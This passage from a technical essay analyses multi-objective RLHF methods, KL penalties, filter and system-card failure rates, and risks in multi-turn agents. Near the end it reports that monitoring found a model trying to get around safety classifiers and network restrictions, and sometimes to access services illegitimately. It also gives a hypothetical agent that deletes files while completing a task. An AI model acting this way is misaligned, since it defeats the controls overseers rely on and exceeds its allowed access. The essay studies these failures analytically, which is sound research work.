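A variant called P-GAPO applies user-chosen weights to the rescaled gradients, and these work differently from weights on rewards. On the front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so after rescaling, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a net push of 0.2 towards the first goal. With exact gradients, P-GAPO would keep moving along the front until it reached the best policy for that goal alone. In practice, the learning rate falls to zero over two epochs, which limits this movement. Random noise also keeps the measured gradients from becoming short, so P-GAPO behaves more like linear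 weighting with different weights.

Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset that judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They set β to 0.05 for every method and scored the results with the same reward models they had used in training:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
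| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Linear weights adapted during training | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, first version | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO scores higher than the adapted linear weights on both goals, by an average of 1.2 points. With β at 0.05, an extra 24 nats of divergence, or only about 0.05 nats per token in a 500-token response, would cancel that lead. Li and colleagues don't report how far each model moved from the reference model, so we can't tell from the table whether GAPO is still ahead once the KL penalty is subtracted. Their printed formula for the harmlessness reward also has the wrong sign on the KL term, probably a misprint, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference.

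Safe RLHF's result suggests that optimisation was unfinished. The only requirement was that average harmlessness be at least zero. An exact optimum can exceed that floor only if it is the same as the model trained for helpfulness alone. Safe RLHF ended well above the floor, at 1.83, and was far less helpful than the helpfulness-only model. Li and colleagues suspect that the harmlessness weight fell too quickly because the starting model already met the floor. That would explain the small gain in harmlessness, but not the shortfall in helpfulness.

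On prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the helpfulness-only model scored 9.44 on helpfulness, while GAPO scored 12.56. An ideal policy for helpfulness has the highest penalised helpfulness on every prompt. The helpfulness-only model therefore fell short of its optimum on these prompts, which were not part of its training, unless GAPO's model had diverged from the reference model by at least 62 nats more than it had.

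The results also depended on the judge. The two versions of GAPO received similar average scores from the reward models on HH-RLHF, 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o, which judged 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness, clearly preferred the first version.

The fronts for different user weights use scores from the training reward models, not GPT-4o judgments. On these scores, P-GAPO did better than linear weighting when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. The same weight represents a different trade-off in each method, so the fair comparison is between whole curves, but a few models per method give only a rough outline of each.

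### PAMA: reinforcing what all goals favour

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that compares *advantages* instead of gradients. An advantage measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then finds the weights that minimize the weighted sum of the advantages, which puts all the weight on the smallest one. Finding these weights takes almost no computation, even for a model with billions of parameters, though the training step that follows still computes a gradient.

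The PAMA paper claims that the method converges to a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change in the parameters improves every goal. Pareto stationarity is weaker than Pareto optimality, but the proof doesn't establish even the weaker property. The paper drops the averages over responses from its derivation and claims that this makes no difference. Suppose the model gives a short response, a long response and a useless one equally often, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both average rewards are 1/3, so no response is above average on both goals. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, every combined advantage is zero and training stops, even though moving probability from the useless response equally to the other two would improve both goals. If PAMA instead applies the rule to advantages averaged over a batch, it puts all the weight on one goal, and the update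 can harm the other.

PAMA nevertheless did well in its experiments. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, a larger GPT-2 to write long, funny responses, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to write long, harmless ones. In all three, PAMA earned higher rewards on both goals than either a fixed weighted sum or an approximate form of MGDA. These goals conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, since a long review can easily be positive. Many responses are therefore above average on both goals, and these are the ones PAMA reinforces.

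He and Maghsudi attribute the weighted sum's poor results to its fixed weights. But a model that is better on both goals also has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights. Unless PAMA's model had a much larger KL penalty, the baseline failed to maximise its own objective, and the theorem about linear weights does not explain its poor results. The comparison includes only one trained policy per method, so it does not trace a front, and the curves show the rewards but not the divergence.

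### Why the studies disagree

MGDA worked reasonably well for Li and colleagues, raising both scores well above the starting model's. When He and Maghsudi used it to combine humour with length, both rewards fell during training. Differences in scale could explain this. Li and colleagues used two reward models of the same kind, whereas a humour classifier and a word count can have gradients of very different sizes, in which case MGDA mostly follows the smaller one. He and Maghsudi also used an approximation called MGDA-UB, while Li and colleagues computed gradients for the network's last layer.

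The studies of helpfulness and harmlessness also used very different penalties. β was 0.5 or 0.1 for MODPO, 0.05 for GAPO and 0.02 for Panacea. The GAPO and Panacea values are roughly comparable because Zhong and colleagues multiplied Panacea's rewards by five to match the scale of the public reward models used for GAPO. Zhou and colleagues could match the divergence of their MODPO models at β = 0.5 by picking the best of 64 drafts, which corresponds to about 3 nats. At β = 0.1, matching it would have taken too many drafts to be practical. Models trained with a light penalty can differ much more in divergence, so unreported differences can account for more of the gap between two methods.

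Parameter averaging did worse than its main competitors in the MODPO, Panacea and GAPO studies alike, as the theory would suggest.

Researchers agree less about whether one network can serve every set of weights. He and Maghsudi describe *Multi-Objective Control*, which trains a single model to follow the user's preferences, as promising but still difficult to scale to billions of parameters. Panacea trained single models of this kind with 7 and 8 billion parameters, though it trained only small corrections to existing models. The adversarial training in *Which Preferences to Train On?* also produces one model for all weights. Its stated objective has no KL penalty, so a better reward front would not show that linear weighting had missed part of the penalised front.

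SURF's experiment on summarising Reddit posts comes closer to testing the penalised front. SURF ranked the same against its competitors with and without the penalty, so divergence doesn't explain its ranking. All the methods compared could still have fallen short of the exact front.

A decline on one goal during training, like the fall in mathematics accuracy that Lu and Jiang observed, is also ambiguous. If the weighted sum kept rising during the decline, the optimiser was working as intended and the developer should change the weights. If the weighted sum was higher when accuracy peaked than after the decline, the optimiser was failing to maximise the sum, and changing the weights might not help.

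## What deployed models show, and how far their training fits the theory

Researchers can train their own models at many different weights, but with a released model they can usually only send prompts and count the harmful answers. The theory does little to predict that count, because exponential tilting leaves a forbidden response with some nonzero probability, which could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

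### Harmful answers that get past a filter

Besides arguing that filters leave residual harm, Dutt and colleagues tested released models on cybersecurity scenarios of their own and on prompts from the unsafe part of PKU-SafeRLHF. Their filters could query a model between 1 and 64 times per prompt and then had to return one of its answers. The simplest filter returned the draft with the lowest risk score, which it calculated from keywords. These are the shares of its answers that counted as harmful:

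| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron Super, 70 billion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Two more elaborate filters had rates 0.01 to 0.04 higher. No model's rate reached zero with any filter, and Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm levels off at a floor.

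The numbers don't establish a floor. With one query, a filter has nothing to choose from, so all three filters should have had the same rate, but on the Llama model their rates were 0.42, 0.44 and 0.45. If chance explains those differences, it could also explain the drop between 16 and 64 queries, which is no larger. Dutt and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used. For the largest model, the rate halved between 1 and 16 queries. If it kept halving with every sixteenfold increase, it would be 0.085 at 64 queries, close to the measured 0.09, and would approach zero.

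The rates fall much more slowly than they would with a good judge. If the Llama model gave harmful drafts 42% of the time on every prompt, a perfect judge choosing among 16 drafts would return a harmful one only when all 16 were harmful, or about once in a million prompts. So either some prompts produce almost nothing but harmful drafts, or the filter often picks the wrong draft.

The scoring makes it hard to tell which. Dutt and colleagues labelled answers without human raters, using rules based on signs such as exploit terminology and step-by-step instructions. Good advice on preventing an attack shares much of its vocabulary with instructions for carrying one out, so the rules may label every draft harmful on some questions. They also chose difficult prompts, so 9% doesn't estimate how often the largest model does harm in ordinary use.

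### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one network with different safeguards, followed in September. Both cover harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its programming interface (API) without added instructions, and also on its chat service, claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Subtracting the published scores from 100% gives these failure rates:

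| Test | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all areas | 3.66% | 1.46% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Single harmful requests, child safety | 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Whole conversations, child safety | 14% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

These rates apply to the models rather than the products, because Anthropic switched off its usual real-time monitoring. The grading was also strict, and many of the responses that failed had discouraged the harmful act but still included some procedural detail.

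For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut the odds of a failure on single requests by a factor of about 12. If every request had the same failure rate, the prompt would have the same effect as raising the ethical weight by 2.5β, but without any training. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

Opus 5 responded appropriately to all the single requests about child safety, but inappropriately at some point in 14% of the longer conversations on the subject. In the one-step theory, the conversation so far is part of the prompt, and the probability of each response before RLHF depends on the prompt. A perfect score on one set of prompts therefore implies little about the score on another.

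### Why zero violations don't establish zero probability

On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. If a model violates a rule with probability p on each request, it passes n independent requests with probability (1 − p)^n. A rate is hard to reconcile with a perfect score if it would produce that score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that avoids this satisfies

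(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if n trials produce no violations, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For Haiku 5.5 the bound is 1%. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million requests without a violation, and no number of trials would bring the bound to zero.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the requests tested. A model that failed one of the 300 requests 95% of the time, and never failed the others, would get a perfect score one time in twenty. For a single request, one safe answer only bounds the failure rate at 95%, and ten safe answers bound it at 26%. The bound also doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. In longer conversations about elections, Haiku 5.5 failed 1% of the time through the API and 2% on claude.ai.

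A developer can calculate the exact probability of any particular text without sampling, but a ban covers far too many texts for anyone to add up their probabilities.

### How far training still uses the KL penalty

It is unclear whether the theory describes the models in these tests. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training after the initial phase as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", but doesn't specify an objective or a value of β. Published research describes training practices in more detail, but it can't establish how common each one is among developers.

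A common algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It draws a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and standardises the scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes responses that scored above the mean more likely. In its original form, it also penalises divergence from a fixed reference model. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) and *REX-RAG* (2025) all use this form. Lambert notes that developers also use the penalty when a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers.

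The KL penalty can be very weak. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of β = 0.001 in experiments on school mathematics problems. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution with that β guarantees only that each response keeps at least e^−1000 of its reference probability. A response at that minimum is still possible in principle but would never appear in practice.

Standardising the scores within each group limits the effect of an ethical weight. Suppose a group of four responses contains one violation, which scores −1, and three harmless answers, which score 0. The standardised scores are −1.73 for the violation and 0.58 for the others, and they would be the same if the violation scored −100. Once violations account for most of the spread in a group, increasing the weight has almost no further effect, so the formula for the weight that meets a given tolerance no longer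 applies.

GRPO's penalty also differs from the one in the theory. For each sampled token, it charges

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

whose average over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the samples come from a slightly older policy and that the formula lacks the factor needed to correct for this, so in general its gradient isn't that of the intended objective.

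The missing factor matters even when the samples are fresh. It then equals 1, but its gradient is not zero. If each response is a single token, the gradient of the charge averages to

−Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y),

which is the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). With that penalty, the optimal policy is βπ_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a forbidden response then falls roughly as 1/w_e instead of exponentially. In the email example with β = 1 and no standardisation, an ethical weight of 10 would leave compliance at 5.3% instead of 0.017%. A tolerance of one in a million would require a weight of about 500,000 instead of 15.1.

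Some methods use a moving reference. In experiments that train from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* penalises divergence from the policy that produced the latest samples. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end. The penalty stabilises the updates but, as in Lu and Jiang's analysis, doesn't stop the model from drifting from its starting point.

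He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine both references. Their penalty is a weighted average of the divergence from the initial model π₀, with weight α, and from the current policy π_t. The exact solution for each round is

π₀^α π_t^(1−α) exp(R/β),

rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose every round reaches its optimum. Each round multiplies the log-ratio of the policy to the initial model by 1 − α and then adds R/β, apart from a constant, so the log-ratio settles at R/(αβ). The final policy is the ordinary exponential tilt of the initial model with αβ in place of β, and the theory applies to it. In the email example with β = 1 and an ethical weight of 2, setting α to 0.1 eventually reduces compliance from 33.0% to 0.008%. With α = 0 the log-ratio never settles.

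He et al. claim that their method lets the policy explore beyond the support of the initial model. Strictly, this is impossible for any positive α, because π₀^α is zero wherever π₀ is. In their helpfulness test, the average reward was 9.52 with their method and 9.07 with the standard algorithm, and their method also achieved a higher reward at the same divergence. Since the exponential tilt gives the highest possible reward for its divergence, the standard algorithm must have fallen short of its optimum.

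Other researchers drop the reference model entirely, particularly when a program can check the answers. He et al. conclude that whether to use the penalty depends on the task. Without the penalty, the finite-weight theorem applies again to the ideal policy, but nothing protects that policy from errors in the reward. If the ethical model fails to detect password instructions wrapped in a story, the best policy tells that story every time, compared with about a quarter of the time with the penalty.

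### Agents that act over many turns

A model that searches the web or runs code acts, observes the result and acts again. Its state includes the results so far and the condition of the computer it is using. Its actions affect which states come next, so the problem is an MDP and planning matters again.

The soft Bellman recursion still works, but it has to average over what the environment might do:

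V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s, a) + E V(s′)] / β),

where s′ is the next state. When a model only adds tokens to a text, the next state is certain. With tools it often isn't, and tilting whole transcripts by their rewards then gives the wrong policy. Suppose that an agent can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or run a search that leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. Both options have an average reward of 1, so the optimal policy also chooses each half the time. Tilting the transcripts would choose the search 61% of the time, as if the agent could make lucky search results more likely.

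Many agents are still trained with methods close to the one-step form.

 

*REX-RAG*, for example, trains a model that retrieves documents, but it uses the usual GRPO objective and a frozen reference model. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* explains, GRPO typically gives every token in an output the same standardised score. If an agent completes its task but deletes someone's files along the way, scoring only the outcome reinforces the deletion along with everything else. Variants that score individual steps can avoid this.

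Small violation probabilities add up over a long task. An agent that violates a rule with probability 0.1% at each step has an 18% chance of at least one violation in 200 steps. Rejection sampling also offers less protection, because an agent can't always undo an action the way a system can discard a bad draft. Blocking forbidden actions one at a time isn't enough if permitted actions can lead to a state where every option breaks a rule. The agent has to avoid such states in advance, which is what value iteration was for.

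Measured failure rates are often higher for agents than for single requests, though the tests differ. When Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 control of a computer and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, it refused 82.6% of them. It also refused 84.3% of the time in a test of 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times. The larger Opus 5.5 refused slightly less often, at 79.5% and 81.0%. Neither test included the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

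Agents can also break rules when nobody asks them to. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. That figure covers only what the monitoring caught. If the rate were 0.01% and the events were independent, an agent that produced 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of making at least one such attempt.
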